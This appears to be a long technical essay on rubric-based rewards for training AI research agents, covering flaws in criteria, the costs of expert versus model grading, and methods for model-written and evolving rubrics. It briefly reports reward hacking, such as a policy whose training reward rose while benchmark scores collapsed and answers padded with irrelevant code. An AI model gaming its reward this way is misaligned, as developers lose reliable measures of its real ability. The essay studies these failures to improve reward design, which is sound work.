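ProfBench's reviewers check that a grader can answer each criterion with yes or no, that the criteria don't overlap, and that together they cover every important aspect of a good answer. The company that collected the data keeps the complete list of checks confidential. Liu and colleagues similarly say that each criterion should contain one requirement, be objectively true or false of the answer, and name specific content, though some of their samples break these rules.

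One sample task is to write a script in which Confucius and Socrates debate life and death. A single criterion in its rubric combines five conditions on format, language, setting, historical accuracy and the balance of the dialogue. A script that meets four of them scores zero on that criterion, the same as a script that meets none.

Splitting a criterion can also lead the judge to credit wrong answers. One chemistry criterion in ProfBench requires a reaction of isopropanol with phosphorus tribromide in diethyl ether. One answer named the solvent in a general remark and the other two substances in a separate step, and the judge failed to connect them. A separate criterion for each substance would have prevented this mistake, but it would also have given full marks to an answer that mentioned the three substances in unrelated reactions.

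Facts that change need a fixed reference date. XpertBench's sample finance task compares the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman between 1 January 2022 and 31 December 2023. Its rubric can therefore state that Lockheed's book-to-bill ratio, which is new orders divided by sales, was about 1.16 in 2023. If the task had been to find the latest ratio, the next annual report could have made the criterion wrong, and training would have penalised agents for finding the new figure. This problem is harder to avoid when the subject is recent, as in the five ResearchRubrics prompts on current events.

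Putting the figure in the criterion also gives the judge all the evidence it needs. Otherwise, the judge would have to look up the ratio or rely on memory. Vague qualities cause a similar problem. Outlier's guide for rubric writers, *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think*, contrasts "well-formatted" with "uses bullet points or a numbered list". Any grader can check for bullet points, but they aren't always good formatting. One ProfBench finance question requires a memo that is mostly continuous text, so a page of bullet points would be a fault.

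Criteria that check numbers need a margin of error, and it is easy to make the margin too wide. The finance rubric allows 2% either way. Northrop's ratio was about 1.14, close enough to the other company's that a report that swapped the two would still meet both criteria. In a ProfBench chemistry task, bringing a mixture of two acids to pH 7 takes 119.38 millilitres of sodium hydroxide, and the criterion accepts any answer within 1 millilitre of that. Wrongly assuming that the acids are completely neutralised at pH 7 gives 120 millilitres, which passes.

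Overlapping criteria distort the weights. XpertBench caps each criterion at 10 points, but in the biology sample, three ten-point criteria reward the same explanation, that a chemical modification of the DNA prevented an enzyme from cutting it. So the explanation is worth at least 30 points.

Sometimes a criterion is wrong. One ProfBench criterion requires the answer to identify substitution as the mechanism that forms an ylide, a reactive compound used in synthesis. In fact, substitution forms a salt, and a base then turns the salt into the ylide. Expert review had not caught this mistake. The judge distinguished the two steps and answered no, while the human grader had answered yes. Wang and colleagues count this as an error by the judge, but the judge's answer is chemically correct.

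### What checkable criteria leave out

Wang and colleagues deliberately left out originality and creativity because they consider both hard to measure objectively, even for people. They asked their question writers to phrase questions so that a good answer doesn't have to be creative. Liu and colleagues likewise dropped tasks in which success depended on subjective preference. Because these choices limit the questions themselves, an agent trained only on questions like these would get little practice at producing an original idea, whatever the criteria were.

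A rubric can capture part of an expert's judgement through implicit requirements and criteria about reasoning. ProfBench classes 63% of its criteria as reasoning, but some of these test little reasoning. One only requires a report on vaccine finance to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. Experts can also write a criterion that requires a recommendation with reasons, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether the reasons justify the recommendation, especially when experts would disagree.

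Proportion is also hard to capture in a rubric. A weight reflects how important a point is, but not whether the report gives it enough space or buries it on page twelve. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from Gemini and OpenAI tended to score higher, with correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.28, and Perplexity's much shorter reports scored lowest. Sharma and colleagues think this is largely because longer reports contain more of the required information, though they don't rule out a bias towards length. Separating the two explanations would require varying the length while keeping the information constant. Even without a bias, a reader with ten minutes might prefer the shorter report. A rubric's author can add a penalty for verbosity, but the judge must then decide what this reader doesn't need.

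The experts who wrote the rubric for the script about Confucius and Socrates tried to include taste. The rubric requires a clever plot, "exquisite and natural" imagery and an ending with a "lingering aftertaste". Two careful readers could easily disagree about all three. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested scored higher in the humanities than in engineering. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 83% and 50%. The scores alone don't show whether the models are better at humanities tasks or the judge too readily marks criteria like these as met.

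There is still a good case for accepting these losses. An overall mark, the obvious alternative, can in principle take account of everything, but it was a worse training reward in the experiments on medical conversations and everyday instructions. With separate criteria, specialists can agree on the verdicts, and a developer who doubts a score can find the criterion responsible and correct it. Agents also still failed many plain requirements in these tests. GPT-5 scored 65.9% on ProfBench even with the relevant documents supplied, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.2% on a subset of 245 XpertBench tasks. A report that misses a third of what an expert expects would probably improve more by being more complete than by being more original.

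That argument is stronger for a benchmark than for a training reward, because an agent trained on a reward that ignores originality may sacrifice it for points elsewhere. The argument also weakens as agents improve. Wang and colleagues suggest that once models do well on objective tasks, the next step might be to measure creativity in professional work, such as devising a new experimental approach in chemistry or a new kind of financial deal.

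## What expert rubrics and expert grading cost per task

An expert writes a rubric once, but every report that the agent produces in training needs a new set of verdicts. Writing a rubric like ProfBench's costs roughly $1,100 to $2,200 in expert pay. Paying a trained person to grade one report against 25 criteria costs about $125, while a model can do it for between a third of a cent and 30 cents. All the costs here are estimates calculated from published hours, pay rates and token counts, and each comes with its assumptions.

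### Writing one rubric

Wang and colleagues report that each ProfBench author spent about 10 to 20 hours on a task. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade training tasks for AI developers, pays them $111 an hour on average, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS. At that rate, a task would cost $1,110 to $2,220 if ProfBench's hours are typical and its authors would earn Mercor's average. Wang and colleagues don't state what they paid, but they say it often exceeded the hourly pay of full-time jobs in the same fields.

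The hours cover the author's time devising the question, writing the rubric and grading answers from three models. At 31 criteria per task, grading requires 93 verdicts, which would take almost five hours at three minutes each. A rubric for an existing question, with no answers to grade, should therefore cost much less than the estimate.

The estimate leaves out pay for reviewers, whose hours Wang and colleagues don't report, and the recruiting company's share. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, estimates that contractors' pay makes up 60 to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so customers pay about $1.43 to $1.67 for every dollar an expert earns. If the same split applied to a ProfBench task, the customer would pay about $1,600 to $3,700.

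ResearchRubrics took 2,800 hours for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours per prompt. That total appears to include the time spent revising and checking each rubric. At $111 an hour, the cost would be about $3,100 per prompt. A lower rate is probably more realistic because the writers weren't specialists in every subject they covered. At $50 an hour, the cost would be about $1,400 per prompt.

### What experts earn

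Mercor's average hourly rate is uncertain. The company gives $91 on its home page and more than $95 on another page, while its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has put the average at around $125. At $91 to $125 an hour, 10 to 20 hours cost $910 to $2,500.

Pay also depends on the profession. The table uses the rates in four Mercor advertisements: *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, *Investment Banking Expert*, *Management Consulting Expert* and *Legal Expert*. The last column is calculated by assuming that a task takes 10 to 20 hours in every profession.

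| Profession | Advertised hourly pay | Pay for 10 to 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | $115–150 | $1,150–3,000 |
| Investment banker | $100–130 | $1,000–2,600 |
| Management consultant | $90–120 | $900–2,400 |
| Lawyer | $70–90 | $700–1,800 |

Rare specialists can cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics. At $400 an hour, a task that takes 10 to 20 hours would cost $4,000 to $8,000.

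Workers can also receive less than the advertised pay. Dagens PS describes a company that promised Swedish-speaking data labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers in the field reported earning as little as €3. Data labelling is simpler work than writing a rubric, but the article also mentions complaints about unpaid tests for AI training jobs in general.

The advertisements quote an hourly rate and no price for a finished rubric. For consultants and bankers, Mercor sets the rate for each project according to its scope and depth. The job descriptions suggest that a fixed price would be difficult because much of the time goes into creating the task, and that time varies more than the time needed to list criteria. A banker might build a financial model of a company from its public filings and then write the rubric for grading an AI's attempt at the same job. A consultant might turn a past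 client engagement into a question and write the reference answer.

### The market for expert judgement

Mercor's payments to experts suggest that demand for their work is growing. Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* reported in February 2026 that the company was paying experts more than $1 million a day. By August, it was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per contractor per day, or an hour and a half of work at $91 an hour, so most probably work part-time.

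Foody says AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Several companies, including Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake and Micro1, compete for the same experts. Gold quotes an analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, who values the industry at $17 billion or more. These totals cover many kinds of expert work for AI developers and don't show how much of the money pays for rubrics, let alone rubrics for research agents.

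Gold also reports that Mercor's experts write a rubric after consulting a team of others in their field. This should catch more omissions than a single author would, but it means paying several people for one rubric. The number of experts needed grows when their tastes differ. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to write rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody concluded that humour varies by place and that the company would need experts in each variety.

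### Paying people to grade one report

The best published figure for grading time comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which collected human verdicts on 2,458 criteria for a benchmark of model judges. Hired annotators and an internal group separately graded every criterion, and the researchers then rechecked each disagreement. The annotation took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per criterion. At $49 an hour, the US reference rate the paper uses for skilled technical annotation, that comes to $24,500, or about $10 per criterion.

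For a report with 25 criteria, the same averages give:

| | One grader | Two graders |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2.5 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Cost at $49 an hour | $125 | $249 |
| Cost at $111 an hour | $282 | $564 |

This arithmetic assumes that every criterion takes the average time and that one grader takes half as much total time as two. The bottom row also assumes that a professional works at the same speed as an annotator.

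The estimates are probably too high for research reports. About a third of the benchmark's criteria concern coding agents, whose logs average 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for the research reports. People who have written a rubric can also evidently apply it faster. At six minutes per verdict, a ProfBench rubric writer would have needed more than nine hours for 93 verdicts, nearly all the time the quickest writer spent on the whole task. At three minutes per verdict, one professional paid $111 an hour would grade a report for about $139.

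But the annotators had an easier job than a professional reviewer. Peng and colleagues told them to judge only from the material supplied and not to open any links in it, so the 12 minutes don't include checking whether cited pages support the report's claims. In a report with dozens of citations, that could take longer than all the rest of the grading. The researchers had also removed criteria that were ambiguous or depended on missing information. They chose the annotators by testing several teams of trained graders. The annotators had at least an undergraduate education but weren't senior professionals in the subject of each report.

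Using one group of graders instead of two halves the cost, but nobody would then know which verdicts to recheck. The two groups disagreed on almost 10% of the criteria (about 235).

### Paying a model to grade one report

A judge that checks one criterion per call reads the whole report each time, so grading a 7,100-token report on 25 criteria takes about 178,000 input tokens. A single call containing all 25 criteria takes about 8,100, assuming 40 tokens per criterion. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, the separate calls cost 18 cents and the single call 0.8 cents, excluding the question, the instructions and the judge's output. In tests on research reports, Peng and colleagues found that combining criteria had small and mixed effects on accuracy.

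Caching removes much of the difference, because providers charge less when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Peng and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both put the report before the criterion in their judge prompts, so all the calls for a report begin with the same text. Wang and colleagues estimate that caching can cut the cost to as little as a tenth when input makes up most of it. With one reading at full price and 24 at a tenth, the separate calls would cost about 2.4 cents.

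Output can cost more than input if the judge reasons before answering. Wang and colleagues let their reasoning judges write up to 32,000 tokens per verdict, whereas the other judges wrote a single token, "Yes" or "No". At $5 per million output tokens, a judge that writes 1,000 tokens per verdict would add 12.5 cents to the cost of grading the report over its 25 verdicts, and caching wouldn't reduce that amount.

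The cost of grading depends heavily on the judge model. Wang and colleagues used actual token counts to calculate what each judge would cost on half of ProfBench, about 3,670 verdicts, at 2025 prices and without caching. Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost $41.46, or 28 cents per 25 verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model set to low reasoning effort, would cost $0.50, or 0.3 cents per 25 verdicts. It scored only 1.5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on their overall measure, which combines agreement with the experts and equal treatment of the models that wrote the answers.

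Some developers ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict, which multiplies the cost by the number of votes. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five votes, although the gains on research reports were modest. With five votes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a report would cost $1.41 to grade, about a ninetieth of the estimated cost of having one trained person grade it.

### Grading every report in a training run

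Shao and colleagues trained their agent for 4,000 steps, with 32 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question, which comes to 1,024,000 reports that each needed a score.

| Who grades | Cost per report | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained people | $249 | $255 million |
| One trained person | $125 | $128 million |
| Model, one call per criterion | 18 cents | $182,000 |
| Model, one call per criterion, with caching | 2.4 cents | $25,000 |
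| Model, one call for all criteria | 0.8 cents | $8,300 |

All the figures in the table are calculated by assuming that every rollout ends in a 7,100-token report with 25 criteria, that people earn $49 an hour and take six minutes per verdict, and that the model costs $1 per million input tokens and produces negligible output. Shao and colleagues' rubrics may well have had fewer criteria. They kept at most five of the criteria added to each rubric during training, and their prompt for the initial rubrics asked for at least five essential elements. With ten criteria per report, having one trained person grade each report would still cost about $51 million in total.

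Human grading would also be too slow. The run took 70 days, or one step every 25 minutes, and each step produced 256 reports. If 256 people at a time graded one report each, around the clock, 4,000 steps would take about 417 days at two and a half hours per report. Splitting each rubric among more graders would shorten the wait but cost about the same, and every grader would have to read the report.

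Even the cost of model grading isn't negligible at this scale. The run used about 27,000 GPU hours, which would cost $54,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Separate calls to the judge would cost more than three times as much without caching, but caching would reduce the cost of judging to less than half that of the GPUs.

### Where expert time goes instead

A rubric is the cheapest way to apply an expert's judgement to many reports, because a model judge can reuse it. Shao and colleagues trained on about 9,000 questions, and each question's rubric served about 114 reports. Assuming ProfBench's hours and Mercor's average pay, an expert-written rubric would have cost $1,110 to $2,220, or about $10 to $20 per report, compared with $125 for a trained person to grade the report. But expert rubrics for all 9,000 questions would have cost $10 million to $20 million. Even $10 million is far more than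 the cost of model grading in the table, which helps explain why developers have models write most training rubrics and save experts for benchmarks and smaller sets of questions.

Experts can also calibrate the judge, by grading a sample of criteria themselves and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. The sample doesn't need to be large. If the judge agrees with the experts about 90% of the time, measuring that rate to within 2 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes

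1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 860 verdicts

At Peng and colleagues' rate of 12 minutes for two graders, this is about 175 hours of work and costs $8,600 at $49 an hour, or $19,400 at $111. The formula assumes that verdicts are independent, but those on the same report probably aren't, because a judge that misreads a passage may get several criteria wrong. A careful test would therefore need more verdicts, from many different reports. A developer would also have to repeat the test after changing the judge or its prompt, and perhaps as the agent's style changes during training.

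Calibration only covers the criteria already in the rubric, so an expert has to audit whole reports to find what the rubric misses. Mercor offers physicians work that includes flagging recommendations that a textbook would support but that are wrong for a particular patient, for example because the patient has another illness or can't get the treatment. A physician who finds such an error can add a criterion for it, which the judge can then apply to every later report on the question.

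Auditing 20 reports from every hundredth step of Shao and colleagues' run would mean reading 800 reports. With one grader per report and the same assumptions as before, this would cost about $100,000 at $49 an hour and $226,000 at $111. The audit would probably reveal any fault that had become common. But if a fault occurred in one report in a thousand, there would be a 45% chance that none of the 800 contained it.

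## Rubrics that a language model writes before training

Expert rubrics are expensive, so developers usually have a language model write the ones for training. The simplest method is to give the model a question and have it list what a good answer should contain, without consulting any sources. If the model has learned no more about the subject than the policy has, its rubric can't require a fact that the policy hasn't learned. This limitation matters most for research agents, which are meant to find information they don't already have.

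Gunjal and colleagues tested how much the knowledge of the model writing the rubrics matters. They had several models write rubrics for medical conversations from memory, then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on each set of rubrics. In the last row of the table, the model writing the rubrics also saw a reference answer.

| Rubric writer | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
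| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| o3-mini with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model writes from memory clearly help. The smallest model used to write them is from the same family as the policy and about the same size, yet its rubrics beat the judge's plain overall mark (23.9%) by 8 points. A model can probably list points that it would forget to include when answering. Using a writer ten times as large added less than a point, while giving o3-mini a reference answer added 3.5 points. The methods below all give the writer something beyond the question.

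### Reference answers

For their two published datasets, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini write them for about 20,000 science questions. They gave the model each question with a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model, and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a likely mistake). The rubrics average 7.5 criteria.

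One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric lists both the formula and the lower dose as essential. A rubric writer working from the formula alone could easily have rewarded the higher dose. However, because the rubric follows the reference answer, any error in that answer also enters the reward.

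A short reference answer helps much less. In one chemistry example, the reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria comes from that sentence, and the model supplied the rest. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", which don't exist (the writer probably meant emulsifiers). One criterion still rewards explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility, so a policy that pointed out the mistake could lose credit for doing so.

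On HealthBench, a small policy trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% it scored with physicians' own rubrics. Training it to imitate expert answers directly gave only 20.4%. At least for this policy, expert answers were therefore much more useful for writing rubrics than as examples to imitate.

Reference answers show what to include but not which mistakes a policy will make. In a separate test, removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting a model's mistakes takes human intuition and expertise.

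### Answers from stronger models

Most open-ended questions have no reference answer. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used answers from language models instead to produce about 110,000 rubrics for medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each write a rubric for a question after being shown an answer to it. A model then merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, it compares two of the best answers and adds harder criteria based on what makes them exceptional, so that strong answers don't all get full marks.

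To test each step, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on medical questions.

| Rubric | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, from the question | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With writing principles and an answer in view | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With drafts from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With the harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Each step helps, but most of the improvement comes from GPT-5.1's plain rubric. The untrained base model scored 22.8 on HealthBench. Some of the improvement comes from learning to behave like an assistant, since the official instruction-tuned version scored 46.7.

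Li, Zhao and colleagues also used their method to rewrite the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' questions. Training on the new rubrics raised the policy's score from 47.7 to 62.1 on HealthBench and from 76.7 to 82.5 on ResearchQA. But the new rubrics were also written by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much newer than the GPT-4o and o3-mini used for the original rubrics. In the table above, the method added 5.3 points over GPT-5.1 alone, so the stronger models may well explain much of the 14.4-point gain on HealthBench.

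This approach transfers knowledge that leading models already have. That is enough to train a 14-billion-parameter model, but a company training the strongest model has no stronger one to use. The rubrics also don't draw on new documents, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't explored long tasks that require multi-step planning.

### Evidence first, then the question

*DEEPRUBRIC* takes its information from documents and writes the question last. For a topic such as corporate social responsibility reporting, the procedure would go as follows:

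1. A program picks the topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, turns it into a broad question and retrieves passages about it.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads the passages and proposes up to six narrower questions, such as who reads the reports or how two standards differ. Its instructions call for at least one question on comparisons, one on risks or failures and one on numbers.
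3. The program retrieves documents for each narrower question and drops any question that they can't answer. It then divides the remaining questions again, down to a third level. The resulting evidence tree has 39 end points, or leaves, on average.
4. The model selects about five leaves, merges their questions into one research question and writes about seven criteria. Some 58% are factual and come with supporting passages. The others ask for comparison, synthesis or reasoning.
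5. GPT-5.1 checks that the evidence supports each criterion and that the question really asks for it. It can repair the question or rubric, but only with evidence from the selected leaves.

The process produced 9,064 questions with rubrics for $180 in model fees, or about 2 cents each. GPT-5.1 revised 91.5% of the drafts and dropped another 7.9%. In over half of the revisions, the main problem was a mismatch between the question and the rubric, although writing them together should prevent this.

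Each question is based on evidence in the documents, so it can be answered from them, but no real user asked it. The Wikipedia copy also dates from December 2018, so the agent gets little practice with recent events.

An ablation kept the questions the same and changed only the rubrics. The scores after 75 training steps are averages over ResearchQA, DeepResearchBench and a set of questions about scientific literature. Before reinforcement learning, the agent averaged 60.8.

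| Source of the rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, not revised | 65.6 |
| Model's memory | 64.8 |
| Passages found by searching with the question | 63.3 |

Rubrics written with ordinary search did worse overall than rubrics written from memory, although they did better on ResearchQA. A search with the question's own words may return passages on one aspect and draw the writer's attention away from the others. Shao and colleagues also compared general, closed-book and search-based rubrics in their work on rubrics that change during training.

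The tree's advantage over memory is 2.3 points with revision and 0.8 without it. The revision doesn't depend on GPT-5.1, since using DeepSeek-V3.2 instead gave an average of 67.0. This test also favours the tree because the questions came from its leaves, so a writer who sees only the question has to guess what its author had in mind. Questions from real users don't come with such a tree.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers took 750 reports by their own agent and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. The judge ranked the original above the corrupted version 93.9% of the time with tree rubrics and 86.8% of the time with search-based rubrics. The difference is too large to be chance, but it may be smaller for other agents, because this one had learned to include the kinds of facts that tree rubrics check.

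### Research into what a good answer needs

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DR-Rubric, a method separate from DeepRubric. DR-Rubric starts with an existing question and uses a research agent to find out how to grade the answer. The agent is instructed to collect facts that any good answer needs, points on which experts disagree, signs of superficial knowledge and mistakes that models often make. It takes up to ten search steps and gathers about 12 pieces of evidence per question. A second prompt turns the findings into equally weighted criteria, which the judge marks as met or not met.

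The research can produce very specific criteria. For a question about whether artificial turf containing recycled plastic can cause permanent lung damage, GPT-5's rubric gives credit for stating how many litres of air an adult breathes per minute during play. A rubric written by the small policy requires only a mention of certain emissions and of the lack of long-term studies. GPT-5's criterion can reward unhelpful detail, since a worried parent probably doesn't need the breathing rate. The prompt includes a request for measurable thresholds, and 96% of GPT-5's rubrics contain at least one.

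Mei and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3-8B that could already search and trained it on 1,000 questions from existing datasets. They varied only the source of the rubrics.

| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| Original datasets | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| Research by GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
| Research by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 |
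| Research by the policy, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 |
| Research by the policy, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 |

Rubrics produced from GPT-5's research were about as good as those that came with the datasets, so the method is mainly useful for questions without a rubric. When the policy did its own research, the first round barely changed its scores on the two research benchmarks, although its score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, improved. Evidently, access to search was not enough if the model could not use it well.

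The experiment can't show how much of GPT-5's advantage came from searching, because Mei and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics that GPT-5 wrote from memory. The results from RubricHub suggest that such rubrics could be quite good.

Searching doesn't guarantee correct criteria either. In the first round, the policy wrote a rubric about preventing strokes in a patient with an irregular heartbeat. One criterion rewarded answers that recommended warfarin together with a newer blood thinner, which is contrary to standard practice. The second round's rubric no longer contained this advice. Mei and colleagues present the case as self-correction, but one example doesn't show how often later rounds fix errors or add new ones.

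Too many rounds can ruin the policy. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the average training reward rose from 0.50 in the third round to 0.66 in the fourth, while the average score on three search benchmarks fell from 51.1 to 22.7. The share of rewards at or near the top or bottom of the scale had already jumped from 5% to 20% in the third round. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping when this share jumps, and never going beyond three rounds without rubrics from an outside source.

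### Do these methods need less data?

Mei and colleagues report that their agents outperform DR Tulu with 1,000 to 3,000 training examples instead of 25,000, but these figures count different things. DR Tulu's 25,000 include 16,000 worked examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, which leaves about 9,000 questions for reinforcement learning. Mei and colleagues' figure leaves out the 1,000 worked examples that their starting model had imitated, and the 3,000 counts the same 1,000 questions three times because they were used in three rounds.

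| | DR-Rubric | DeepRubric | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples before reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 200 | 16,000 |
| Questions for reinforcement learning | 1,000 | about 9,000 | about 9,000 |
| Rollouts | about 20,000 per round | 71,680 | 486,400 |

The number of DR-Rubric rollouts is calculated from four attempts per question and five passes through the data. The DR Tulu figure is for a version trained for 1,900 steps, less than half the length of the run that Shao and colleagues describe.

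By this count, DR-Rubric used a ninth as many questions for reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether its agents are better, because DR Tulu's scores differ between papers. Mei and colleagues reported that DR Tulu scored 67.1 on ResearchQA and 35.5 on DeepResearchBench. *DEEPRUBRIC*, in which the agents used live search, reported 74.3 and 43.4 for DR Tulu, slightly above the best DR-Rubric results on both benchmarks.

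The likely reason is that Mei and colleagues tested every agent on a fixed collection of saved documents. DR Tulu did worse on DeepResearchBench this way than the untrained Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the setting didn't suit it. When Mei and colleagues tried one of their own third-round agents with live search, its scores fell from 72.6 to 65.8 and from 39.9 to 31.7, but they didn't report a live test of DR Tulu. Their results show that 1,000 questions can improve a small agent by a few points, but not that the agent matches DR Tulu in normal use. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because GPT-5's rubrics added 3.8 points on ResearchQA, where one agent's score varied by 2.2 points with the number of test questions.

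DeepRubric's claim is better supported. Its agent averaged 68.3 after 750 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after 9,700. Part of that 13-fold difference comes from using local documents instead of live search and from different hardware, as DeepRubric acknowledges. But DR Tulu also used nearly seven times as many rollouts, a count that neither factor affects. The two agents started from similar scores, 60.8 and 59.9.

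The rubrics explain only part of this efficiency. After 75 steps, or 38,400 rollouts, the agent trained with tree rubrics had gained 6.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the agent trained on the same questions with rubrics written from memory. Much of the speed must therefore come from other differences, such as the questions, the search tools or the training settings. The variety of questions seems to matter. Training for twice as long on the original 9,000 questions lowered the average slightly, to 68.1, while training for that long on 18,000 questions raised it to 69.4.

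### What the benchmark scores leave open

Most of these gains are on benchmarks where a model judge also grades the answers against a rubric or similar criteria, which may favour policies trained the same way. Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, for training and for HealthBench. The DeepRubric researchers used different judges for training and testing, but those judges could still share a bias.

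Results from RubricHub show how far a rubric score can depart from other measures of ability.

| Model | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B trained with RubricHub | 86.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with RubricHub | 83.5 | 48.5 |

The 4-billion-parameter model beats GPT-5 on scholarly questions but is far behind on a science test with known answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues hadn't trained either small model to search, yet both scored higher on ResearchQA than DR Tulu, which does search. Some of the training questions came from the ResearchQA collection, so the models had trained on similar rubrics. They may have learned to cover more of what a scholar would want, which is a real skill, but a high score on ResearchQA is not good evidence that a model can do research.

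Multiple-choice tests don't need a model judge, but they don't test report writing. Human comparisons of reports are the best check, and of the two studies that trained search agents, only DeepRubric includes such a comparison. Three evaluators with research experience compared its agent's reports with DR Tulu's on 30 questions, without knowing which agent wrote each report. By majority vote, they preferred DeepRubric's report 12 times and DR Tulu's 8 times, with 10 ties. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The margin was wider for factual support, at 15 to 7, but even that could be chance. The evaluators also compared two complete systems, so the results can't show whether training with evidence trees produces better reports than training with rubrics written from memory.

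## Rubrics that are rewritten during training

A fixed rubric gradually goes out of date as the policy changes. The policy learns to pass criteria that used to separate its good reports from its bad ones. Its searches find relevant facts that the rubric doesn't reward. The policy can also develop faults that the rubric's author had no reason to expect.

Shao and colleagues found one such fault in a small experiment without search tools. They trained Qwen3-8B on a single request, for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The rubric's only criterion was that the answer mention the first paper to propose RAG. Some of the answers contained Python programs, which the criterion did not penalize. One program loads a file of survey responses and measures how similar they are, so the model had apparently taken "survey" to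 mean a questionnaire. In a second run, a language model could add criteria during training. It added penalties for irrelevant code, and the programs became rarer. A fuller fixed rubric might have had the same effect, since a program is unlikely to meet many criteria about the literature.

### How DR Tulu's rubric changes

The method behind DR Tulu, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, works like this for each question:

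1. Before training, a program searches with the question, and a language model writes the initial criteria from the top ten results. These criteria stay in the rubric permanently. About 4,000 of the 9,000 questions come from Gunjal and colleagues' datasets and start with the rubrics supplied there.
2. When the question comes up in training, the policy produces eight rollouts, each with its own searches.
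3. GPT-4.1 reads the question, the current criteria and all eight rollouts, including the search results. It looks for differences in quality that the criteria miss and writes up to five new ones. These can be positive or negative, and a positive one can reward a useful fact that a search turned up. If the rubric already covers everything, GPT-4.1 can add nothing.
4. The judge scores the eight reports on the initial criteria, any criteria kept from earlier steps and the new ones. The policy learns from the resulting rewards.
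5. For every added criterion, the program calculates the standard deviation of the eight scores. It deletes criteria with a standard deviation of zero and keeps at most five others, those with the highest values.

A new criterion therefore affects at least one update, even if the program deletes it right afterwards. Criteria that survive are next used when their question comes up again, which happened roughly once every 275 steps in the main run, or about 14 times per question. The policy may have changed a good deal by then.

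The model writing the criteria has more information than the policy because it sees what eight separate searches found. If one rollout finds an important regulation and the other seven miss it, a new criterion can reward the report that uses it. Shao and colleagues used a model with web access to check how specific and accurate the criteria were. About 52% of the evolving criteria stated a particular fact, compared with 22% of criteria written from memory, and the checking model found none of the evolving criteria false. But it was told not to mark a criterion down when it couldn't find evidence either way, so some of those facts may be unconfirmed.

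### What the pruning keeps

Suppose GPT-4.1 has added four criteria to the rubric for the question about corporate social responsibility, and the program may keep only two. The judge gives each of the eight reports a yes or no on each criterion.

| Added criterion | Reports it applies to | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a short answer | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Explains that EU rules cover a company's effects on society as well as its financial risks | 3 of 8 | 0.48 | Kept |
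| Invents a quotation (negative) | 1 of 8 | 0.33 | Deleted |
| Cites at least one source | 8 of 8 | 0 | Deleted |

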